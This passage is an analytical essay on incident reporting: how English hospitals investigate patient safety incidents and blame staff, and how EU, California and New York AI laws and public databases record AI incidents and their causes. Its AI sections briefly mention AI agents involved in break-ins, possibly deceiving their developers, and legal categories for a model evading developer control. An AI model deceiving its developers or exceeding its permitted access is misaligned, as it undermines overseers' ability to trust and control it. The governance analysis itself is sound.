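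### What reporting systems have achieved

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of hospital reporting systems in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* Eight of the studies compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, and they gave no firm evidence that reporting works better. At one English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre that appeared in patients' records. But in an Australian intensive care unit where senior doctors encouraged reporting, it revealed more preventable incidents than a review of the records did, and at lower cost. A hospital that relies on either source alone will miss whole types of incident. Staff in the Australian unit reported near misses and equipment faults that they did not write in patients' notes, while the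 records contained infections and untreated pain that nobody had reported.

The other 35 studies looked at what organisations did with the reports. Many had changed a policy, trained staff or introduced new technology, but few had good evidence that patients benefited. One hospital began having two people check each medicine after reports of dispensing errors, and medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. A secure hospital in Wales used its reports to find the hours when violence and self-harm peaked, changed its staffing, and recorded significantly fewer incidents over two years. This result is more convincing than most drops in reported incidents, because staff can't easily overlook a violent incident. Overall, Stavropoulou and colleagues found some changes to how staff worked, but little evidence of better outcomes or of changes to the management decisions behind errors.

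Reporting also takes up a lot of time. English health organisations filed 612,414 reports in six months of 2011 and 2012, and the review cites an estimate that the time spent on forms was equivalent to 1,184 full-time employees. Staff often hear nothing back. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 267 staff at five English hospitals. A third had never reported an incident. Of those who had, 28% had received feedback and 60% had noticed similar incidents since. An earlier study cited in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* found that only 3% of processed reports included a written recommendation for preventing a repeat. Many reports may not need their own recommendation, but a nurse who reports the same fault four times and sees no change has good reason to stop,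 even without fear of punishment.

It is still unclear how much a supportive response to one incident makes staff more willing to report the next. Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues (2026), in *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, reviewed 44 studies published since 2021 on how organisations treat staff after an incident. None followed staff forward in time to measure, as a main outcome, whether they reported more incidents or near misses. The review covered only staff affected by an incident, so it would have left out studies of reporting among staff in general. The gap is still striking, because more reporting is one of the main reasons hospitals give for not punishing people. The surge in reports from Danish air traffic controllers after the 2001 law remains better evidence than anything in the review.

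### The Serious Incident Framework

From 2010 to 2023, the Serious Incident Framework set out which incidents organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS) should investigate and how. The written policy already had most of the features that reformers wanted, such as looking at systems, involving families and avoiding inappropriate blame. For *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues (2025) interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, to find out why a policy designed for learning had led to so little learning.

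Much of the trouble came from the main trigger for an investigation, which was serious harm, such as an unexpected or avoidable death or injury. Severity depends partly on luck, so it is a poor guide to what an organisation can learn. One trust had to investigate 44 pressure ulcers in a year, and the same five or six contributing factors kept appearing in the reports. But if a ward had a sudden run of falls that injured nobody badly, no single fall would meet the criteria. The two near misses at the invented hospital, where pharmacists caught a child's wrong dose before it reached the ward, would probably not have qualified either.

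The deadlines made this worse. A trust had two working days to notify the body that paid for the care, 72 hours to review the incident, and 60 working days to finish an internal investigation. The paying bodies and the health regulator checked whether trusts met these deadlines, which is much easier to measure than whether they learned from the incident. One member of a safety team recalled that an action "needs to be green as opposed to anything else", green meaning completed. Many investigators did the job on top of their normal work, and some had no training. Contact with families was one of the first things to suffer, and relatives often received only the final report.

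The staff recalling these experiences were moving to a new policy that its supporters had promoted as better, so they may have judged the old one harshly. But Louch and colleagues found similar problems in 19 earlier studies. In a survey of 29 mental health trusts, 27 relied mainly on root cause analysis, but only 16 gave their investigators protected time. Of 222 trusts that published reports on learning from deaths, 37 mentioned involving or supporting bereaved families.

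### How trusts now choose what to investigate

The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework replaced the old policy. NHS England published it in August 2022, and trusts had to follow it from autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*). National rules still require investigations of some events. Otherwise, each trust sets priorities based on its risks and what it expects to learn, and can respond less intensively to incidents likely to teach it less. Trusts can also examine near misses and patterns across several incidents.

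The trust with 44 pressure ulcers could now investigate a few of them together and spend the remaining time on prevention. The hypothetical hospital could investigate the two doses that its pharmacists caught before any child was hurt. But the freedom to choose also lets managers avoid investigating an incident that would embarrass them, which was harder when a death triggered an investigation automatically. A trust could guard against this by publishing its priorities in advance and recording why it declined to investigate a serious case.

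The framework recommends a model called the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) to guide the questions. It divides the conditions of work into six parts. Applied to the overdose of gentamicin, they lead to questions like these:

| Part of the work system | Questions about the overdose |
|---|---|
| People | What did the nurse and the pharmacist each know about the child? How tired was the pharmacist? |
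| Tasks | How many drafts did the pharmacist have to clear in an hour, and what did a proper check involve? |
| Tools and technology | Why did the AI tool accept a weight without a unit? Why was the weight on a second tab? |
| Internal environment | Did noise or interruptions make it hard to concentrate? |
| Organisation | Who could switch off the maximum dose for children? How could staff report a near miss? |
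| External environment | What testing did regulators require of the supplier? Could the hospital demand a change to the screen? |

The pharmacist takes up only part of one of the six rows, so a team that fills in all of them cannot easily conclude "reviewer error". The team also has to consider how the answers combine, which it can miss if it fills in each row separately. For example, a weight on a second tab is a nuisance when the pharmacist has ten drafts to check, but dangerous when there are hundreds and the dose limit is off. SEIPS also doesn't show which problem to fix or how to fix it, and this was already the weak point of root cause analysis.

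### What changed in the investigation reports

*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a small number of reports written under the two frameworks at a large mental health trust in England. The researchers took all seven full investigations that the trust completed under the new framework in the year from January 2024, and seven chosen at random from the 28 it completed under the old one in the year from January 2022. They scored each report from 0 (little evidence) to 2 (good evidence) on eight questions about its quality, then classified every action it recommended.

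| Measure | Root cause analysis | Systems-based investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Involving the people affected (average score) | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Taking a systems approach (average score) | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Treating human error as a symptom of a system problem (average score) | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Avoiding the language of blame (average score) | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Making systems-focused, evidence-based recommendations (average score) | 1.00 | 1.86 |
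| Actions recommended | 57 | 136 |
| Share of actions in the weakest category | 82% | 89% |

The clearest gains were in involving the people affected and in taking a systems approach. The improvements on human error and blame were small and, with so few reports, could be due to chance. The scoring tool was designed for the new method, so it favours reports that follow that method. The researchers who scored the reports also worked for the trust.

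The actions changed much less than the language. The share of actions in the weakest category, administrative controls such as training, policies and reminders, rose slightly. Under both methods, the most common recommendation was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. Policy updates rose from 5% to 18% of actions. These percentages are not comparable with those from the Australian audit of root cause analyses, because that audit rated a policy review as medium.

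The rise from 82% to 89% makes the new reports look worse than they are. The seven older reports contained 10 actions above the weakest category, and the seven newer ones contained 15, so investigators proposed slightly more strong or moderately strong actions per report. They also proposed many more weak ones, which raised the average from eight actions per report to 19. One manager told Mesinioti and colleagues of departments with lists of 20 actions, many of them left undone, so the weak actions may take staff time away from the better ones.

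But the trust also investigated fewer incidents. If the seven older reports were typical, all 28 would have produced about 228 actions in a year, compared with 136 from the seven new investigations. The total burden may therefore have fallen, unless the trust's lighter reviews also led to many actions.

Differences between the incidents may explain part of the result. Five of the new investigations concerned non-accidental deaths and two concerned homicides, whereas the older ones included a medication error and a case of worsening physical health. Software can block a wrong dose, but a barrier against suicide in the community is much harder to design. Despite its new freedom, the trust still reserved its fullest investigations for deaths. National rules may have required some of these, and the trust may have examined near misses in other ways, but no full investigation in the sample began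 with a near miss instead of a death.

### Staff who still expect blame

Staff can keep expecting blame after their employer adopts a just culture policy. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers at a hospital trust in the English Midlands. Only three of the 20 had heard the term "just culture", and two consultants who led root cause analyses had not. Junior doctors feared that investigators would scapegoat them or treat them unfairly because of their race. Four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician convicted of manslaughter in 2015 after a six-year-old boy died in a hospital with serious problems of its own.

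The researchers also watched five meetings in which senior staff reviewed deaths and incidents. The staff left out names and looked for organisational causes. The junior doctors' fears may therefore have been worse than the reality at this trust, but they had little chance to find out because none of them attended the trust-level meetings. Inviting them would take almost no effort, though it might not fully reassure them, since a criminal court or professional regulator can still act regardless of hospital policy.

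*Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* (van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar worry among staff at two Dutch hospitals and three mental health organisations that had volunteered to work on just culture. Staff valued open discussion of incidents, but they knew that a report could reach the national inspectorate or a medical court. One compared that possibility to a sword of Damocles. The inspectorate had asked for the study because it wanted organisations to learn from incidents, but staff still feared that it might use what people said.

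England's new framework has raised hopes of less blame but has not ended it. Challinor, Berzins and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, interviewed 19 staff at two mental health trusts early in the change. None preferred root cause analysis, and most hoped the new approach would reduce blame. But one doubted that consultants who had been through a systems-based investigation would call it blameless. Another recalled that executives sometimes resisted organisation-wide recommendations and preferred extra supervision for one nurse.

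Some interviewees thought that blame had moved from frontline staff to middle managers. One of them considered this right because managers control more of the conditions in which people work. But managers who expect to be blamed for every incident have a reason to discourage staff from reporting them, and one interviewee described junior staff who feared bad shifts or exclusion by colleagues if they spoke up. Fully protecting staff who report incidents therefore requires some protection for their managers too.

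### Whether protection weakens accountability

To a bereaved family, a blame-free investigation can look like professionals protecting one another, because the family is told that "the system" failed and the people who ran it keep their jobs. A regulator may worry that a dangerous practitioner will go unnoticed because each investigation treats that person's conduct as a symptom of something else. Some staff share this concern. One interviewee in Challinor and colleagues (2025) worried about "missing the bad apple" and was not sure that investigations detected malpractice robustly enough. In the Dutch study, a participant recalled that many colleagues had noticed warning signs, but the participant was reluctant to single anyone out.

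The usual answer to families is a duty of candour, which requires health organisations to tell patients when care has harmed them and to apologise. A family can then get a full account without anyone being disciplined. But hospitals do not always comply. Louch and colleagues describe a review of 33 harmful incidents in the endoscopy department of a large English trust. Staff had recorded a spoken apology in 23 cases and offered or sent a letter in 20, typically after about a month. All 20 letters invited questions for the investigation, but according to the records, only seven patients or families were told the outcome. Most of the bereaved parents in a separate group discussion had not known that hospitals formally review a baby's death.

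Families can't judge whether an investigation was fair if they know nothing about it. The evidence from before the new framework supports the objection on this point, although poor communication was more to blame than protection for staff. The mental health trust's newer reports all scored full marks for involving the people affected. This is an improvement if families also felt involved, but nobody asked them as part of that study.

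The answer to regulators is that just culture does not protect deliberate harm or gross negligence. Tasker and colleagues distinguish it from a "no-blame" culture, which fails to deal with unacceptable behaviour. The exclusion is sound in principle, but it works only if somebody looks for the conduct it covers. An investigation of one incident may miss a pattern spread across several. A hospital could have someone outside the investigation check whether the same person keeps appearing in incidents. The check would need to account for workload and difficulty, since a pharmacist who clears twice as many drafts as a colleague will tend to appear in twice as many incidents, and a doctor who takes the hardest cases will also tend to appear more often.

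Restorative approaches offer a different kind of accountability. In the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's version, the organisation asks who was hurt, what they need and who must meet those needs. The person who made the error may have to explain it to the patient or help correct its cause. One of the Dutch mental health organisations used some of this approach after staff had crossed sexual boundaries with patients. Two of those patients met team members to discuss what had happened and what the organisation should learn. Sexual misconduct is not an honest error, so such a meeting cannot replace discipline or a criminal investigation. But it can give victims an explanation and a say in prevention, which dismissal alone would not.

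These replies counter the claim that protection must weaken accountability, but they don't show that accountability works well in practice. Most of the evidence also comes from staff, who have more to gain from protection than patients do. The five patient and carer representatives who advised Challinor and colleagues (2025) trusted clinicians to take part in investigations, but didn't trust the outcome once senior executives became involved. If that view is common, families may object more to executives influencing an inquiry into their own organisation than to leniency towards a nurse.

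### Effects on staff, reports and patients

Researchers know most about the effects on staff. Of the 44 studies that Kyriakeli and colleagues reviewed, 40 measured distress or recovery. Staff who felt supported, or who worked in a less punitive culture, generally reported less distress. They were also less inclined to leave, though no study tracked who left. At one children's health system, 63% of distressed staff who had been offered a colleague's support showed burnout, compared with 75% of those who had not. But most of the studies surveyed staff only once, so it is unclear whether support reduces distress or people in distress judge their employer more harshly.

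Some evidence suggests that investigations improve as well. One of the 44 studies followed an organisation that introduced a restorative approach to incidents. Reviewers went from making 1.9 recommendations per incident to 3.9, and the share with a plan for checking whether they had been carried out rose from 64.8% to 96.0%. Independent auditors rated the later recommendations as stronger, but still classed 61.3% as weak. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the organisation may have contributed. Together with the comparison of reports from the English trust, it suggests that kinder, broader investigations can produce more recommendations and better follow-up, but that most recommendations still rely on people remembering to behave differently.

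There is very little evidence on harm to patients. In one study, intensive care nurses received a mindfulness-based support programme, and recorded adverse events fell from 50 to 33. The hospital had changed its reporting procedures and made its treatment of errors less punitive at the same time, so Edmondson's problem applies here too, and nobody can tell how much of the change was in events and how much was in what staff recorded. If the less punitive rules encouraged reporting, the true fall may have been larger than the recorded one. The study also compared different years without adjusting for the number of patients.

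Trusts in England did not all switch to the new framework on the same day, so researchers could compare those that switched early with those that switched late. They would have to measure harm by reviewing a random sample of patients' records in the same way at every trust, because staff should report more incidents if the framework succeeds. They could also count how many recommendations each trust had carried out a year later. The Response Study, a research programme that produced the interviews about the old framework and the review of earlier practice, is studying the new framework as trusts adopt it.

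## What AI incident laws and databases ask about causes

English hospitals follow national rules on which incidents to investigate, but until recently AI companies mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. Three laws require them to report certain incidents to a public authority: Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Only the EU law also requires companies to investigate.

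### Three reporting duties

Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and migration control. The American laws cover frontier developers, which train the largest general-purpose models. New York sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, so its law doesn't cover a capable model trained with less computing power.

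The table below is based on the European Commission's *Article 73* (including amendments up to July 2026), Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53's reporting section, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It takes the EU's definition of a serious incident from the full quotation in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

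| | Article 73 (EU) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Unclear; probably little practical effect before December 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Events to report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
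| Who must report | The provider | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
| Deadline | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
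| Near misses | No | Only under the deception clause | Only under the deception clause |
| Causal investigation | Yes, by the provider | No | No |
| Who sees the report | National authorities, which notify the European Commission | The Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other officials; the legislature and governor get a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share it with other officials; state leaders get a yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
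| Protection for the person who reports | None in Article 73; Article 87 applies EU whistleblower law to reports of breaches of the Act | Whistleblower protections for developers' employees | None in the Act |

New York's text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control.

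SB 53 is therefore the only one of the three that clearly binds companies in December 2026. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect in January. The final version drops the whistleblower protections and outside audit requirement in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would override state AI laws, so all of these could be short-lived.

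It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it may have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the delayed Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and without them it is hard to say which systems Article 73 covers. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk rules that the amendment delays.

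The Commission is also late with its guidance. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft for comment that September.

### What the reports must contain

California and New York each require their reporting forms to cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The "reasons" concern which part of the legal definition the event meets, not what caused it. A developer whose on-call staff let a dangerous test continue could comply by writing that staff did not stop it, or without mentioning the staff at all. Officials must review each report, but these provisions give them no express power to interview employees or demand records.

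Article 73 goes further by requiring the provider to investigate the incident and the AI system "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

The weakness is that the provider investigates its own product. In the invented hospital where a child received too much gentamicin, the supplier of the AI tool has the test records and knows why the child's weight appeared on a second tab. It does not have the pharmacists' rota or know who switched off the dose limit for children. It also has a commercial reason to conclude that the pharmacist used the tool badly. The hospital's safety committee could have examined the queue but not the supplier's design decisions. Article 73 does not require the supplier and the hospital to investigate together.

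The overdose might not fall under Article 73. If the tool counts as a medical device, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the provider would report the injury under medical device rules. The two earlier doses that pharmacists caught in time would not qualify, because the EU definition covers only harm that has happened. Amazon's Kiro outage would almost certainly fall outside all three laws. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so SB 53 would cover it only if lawyers accepted that the agents had deceived their developer in the way the law describes.

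### Human oversight duties and the reviewer

Two other articles of the AI Act could affect how an investigator judges a human reviewer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Digital Omnibus postponed both articles, so no court has yet applied them to a reviewer's mistake, and their effect on blame is a matter of interpretation.

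They could protect the pharmacist, because an investigator would have to ask whether the hospital gave the pharmacist real authority and support, and whether the supplier's screen let the pharmacist interpret a dose. Placing the patient's weight on a second tab counts against the supplier. If the queue allowed twenty seconds per draft, the hospital could hardly claim it had supported its reviewer. On this reading, an investigator who finds "reviewer error" must then ask who failed to equip the reviewer.

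The same duties could also make the pharmacist easier to blame. The hospital will probably keep a file to show that it complies, naming the pharmacist as the overseer and including a training certificate and a policy that any pharmacist may reject a draft. After an overdose, that file looks like proof that the pharmacist had everything needed to prevent it. Kroll and colleagues warned that an organisation can decide who will take the blame before anything goes wrong, as the hospital would do with this file.

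Much depends on how "support" is interpreted, because neither article mentions time or workload. The duty to be aware of automation bias is also weak protection, because physicians in Pakistan still accepted wrong advice after 20 hours of training. A regulator could make the protective reading more likely by asking for evidence that a training certificate doesn't provide: how many outputs reviewers check per hour, how often they overrule the system, and what happens when they do.

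### What public databases can show

Until official reports accumulate, researchers depend on public databases, which draw mainly on the news. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions. The database includes "near harm" as well as alleged harm. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news events into incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that underreporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

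A lower bound on harm tells us little about causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) instead examines what happened after each of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports. The database names both the developer and the deployer in 71.5% of incidents, so somebody could in principle have explained what went wrong.

Editors had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents as responses from a responsible party. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, and none of the five had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and others, or comments that journalists or regulators had obtained from the company.

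Those comments often blamed a third party or the user. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That may be true, but it shifts responsibility to hospitals without showing that they had the data or staff to do so. *Sports Illustrated*'s publisher, accused of running AI-written articles under invented bylines, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

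The response to an incident may also depend on who was harmed, though the evidence here is only two cases from one company. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to the public, but it opened an official inquiry within a month when another incident harmed an organisation.

Richards and colleagues also conclude that an identifiable culprit does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the AI make up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. For incidents with no known developer or deployer, the figures are 9.4% and 29%. This is weak evidence about how companies behave, because most incidents in the second group involved deepfakes with no known company to respond, so the tags recorded other people's reactions.

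The database contains a counterexample to Elish's moral crumple zone. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists blamed Tesla and not the driver. They noted that it was the third such collision with a parked emergency vehicle. A crash is harder to blame on one careless driver when other drivers have had the same kind of crash, which is a good argument for studying incidents in groups.

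### Why the news seldom reaches the organisation

A reporter can usually find out who was hurt, which product was involved and what the company says. Staffing levels, test results and the reasons for design decisions stay inside the organisation unless an employee leaks them or an official inquiry publishes them. Macrae could trace the Tempe crash to Uber's management largely because the NTSB had released its files. Richards and colleagues point out that most incidents in the database have no such files.

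The way incidents and reports are selected widens the gap. News outlets prefer surprising or controversial events, nearly all the reports in the database are in English, and a few editors submitted hundreds of them. One prolific contributor stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

Some invented figures show how counting causes in a database built from press reports could mislead. Suppose organisational failures contribute to 60% of incidents and frontline workers' mistakes to 50%. If the press uncovers 10% of the organisational failures and 80% of the mistakes, the database will show organisational failures in 6% of incidents and frontline mistakes in 40%. The less common factor would appear almost seven times as often as the more common one. Adding more press reports would not correct this, because they would also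 miss most of the organisational failures.

### Proposals for better records

Sidhu and colleagues compare existing definitions, monitoring practices and report forms, and propose their own guidelines and template. They note that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, although companies may do more than they publish.

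Their monitoring guidelines rest on five principles. Monitoring should continue for as long as the system is in use, balance missed incidents against false alarms, leave a record that outsiders can trace, capture the extent of any harm, and protect privacy. Several guidelines would help an investigator look beyond the reviewer. Companies should log model updates, changes to an agent's access to tools, and deployment approvals. They should also record changes to safeguards and oversight as these occur, and store logs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. With such records, an outsider could have learned who gave the AWS engineer's role its broad permissions.

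The guidelines also call for limiting the number of alerts so that the people who handle them aren't overloaded. Those people are still needed alongside automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents.

But no guideline requires a company to record how many outputs each reviewer checks or how often reviewers overrule the system. A log of every click could show that a pharmacist had an impossible workload, but a manager could also use it to discipline whoever works fastest. Under the privacy guidelines, companies should limit monitoring data to detecting and documenting incidents, and that limit would need to protect staff as well as customers.

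### The gentamicin overdose on the proposed form

The template is for a first report made soon after the incident, and reporters can add details later. They can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did without explaining why, then identify the system, its intended and actual use, and the harm. The last section covers causality. Reporters describe suspected contributing factors, technical and non-technical, in their own words, then choose from a list of boxes that includes "model issue", "user behaviour", "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps".

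The invented hospital's first committee could complete this form in a few minutes. It would write that the tool drafted an overdose and a pharmacist approved it, then tick "user behaviour". Every answer would be true, but the form would not prompt the committee to look further.

A committee that had investigated properly could record much more, but it would have to decide for itself where each finding belonged.

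| Finding about the reviewer | Where it could go | What the form asks |
|---|---|---|
| Workload: a crowded queue, after hundreds of correct drafts | Contributing factors | Only for factors in "human use" or the organisation generally |
| Information: the child's weight was on a second tab | Deployment configuration, or contributing factors | Nothing about what the reviewer could see |
| Authority: whether the pharmacist could delay a draft or restore the dose limit | Deployment configuration | How autonomous the system was, but not what power the reviewer had |
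| Warning signs: two near misses the month before | Known limitations or safety measures | Nothing about earlier near misses |

A European Commission template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", which directs attention to the software and away from the queue. The template is still better than the four items in the American laws, because it lists organisational context and governance as possible factors. Forms that offer "human error" as a category, such as the OECD's reporting framework, may encourage a reporter to stop there, although the OECD's framework also lists overreliance on AI and lets reporters distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor.

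The proposed form would be more useful if anyone who ticks "user behaviour" had to state, in a follow-up report, how much work the user had, what information was on the screen, and whether the user could stop the system. The hospital may not know all this on the first day, but it could find out within a few weeks. The form also appears to require the reporter's full name but, unlike NASA's reporting system for pilots, has no instruction for the recipient to remove it.

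### The case for compulsory reports

The strongest evidence for making incident reporting mandatory is how little companies report voluntarily. The AI Incident Database invited developers and deployers to submit their own accounts, and Richards and colleagues found no sign that any had done so directly. OpenAI and Anthropic published a great deal about their models' break-ins in 2026, but they chose when to publish and what to leave out. A public authority that receives reports from every company can also notice when the same fault appears in several companies' products, which no single company can do. Some researchers want mandatory reporting to cover all incidents and near misses, because harms that look trivial individually can be serious together. Sidhu and colleagues note that this would mean more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports.

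A legal duty to report incidents may not lead to reports if its scope is vague. Article 55 of the AI Act, separate from Article 73, already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily. New York avoids one such ambiguity. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), its reporting period starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident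 has happened, whereas California's duty begins only once one definitely has.

### How liability could make reports defensive

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats incident reporting as a way both to give early warning and to establish "clear accountability" for providers and, to some extent, users. These purposes may conflict, because a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to write as little as possible about its own part in an incident. Aviation assigns them to separate proceedings.

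New York's law lets large developers argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. This is fair in principle, since a customer may well have misused the model. The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), adds that when an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its report. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as allowing companies to hedge about what was within their control. A careful lawyer will therefore look for someone else to mention, and the customer's human reviewer is an obvious choice.

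The penalties do little to discourage this. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report. In an invented example, if an unreported incident has a 50% chance of coming to light, staying silent costs the developer at most $500,000 on average. If a frank report raises the chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by one percentage point, it costs $1 million on average. A short report that omits causes satisfies the law and avoids both the fine and the added lawsuit risk. Heavier fines would therefore lead developers to file more short reports without making them franker about causes.

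These figures leave out a company's reputation and its interest in preventing a repeat, and those motives may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic published more than four items. We also don't yet know how defensive companies will be in official reports. They made most of the evasive comments in the AI Incident Database to the press, and they may be more open with a regulator in confidence.

It is unclear how much confidence they can have. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but neither reporting section bars courts from using the reports as evidence. Federal law does bar this for NTSB accident reports. New York's office must also consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties under the same law. California's whistleblower protections, which Center Forward (2026) describes, are meant for employees who raise concerns about their employer,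 and may not help an on-call engineer who wants to admit a mistake.

Lawmakers could separate the two purposes by asking for two documents. The first would be a brief factual notice, filed within days, which regulators could use to enforce the law. The second would be a confidential account of contributing factors, filed some months later. Victims could not use its conclusions in court, but they could still obtain the underlying logs and testimony. New York's office may be able to collect the second document without new legislation, because it can already consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident. Barring the account from civil suits would probably need a new law.

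California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires it to contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents officials have reviewed. The law does not require the summary to include the causes of those incidents, and the incident reports it is based on may not include them either.
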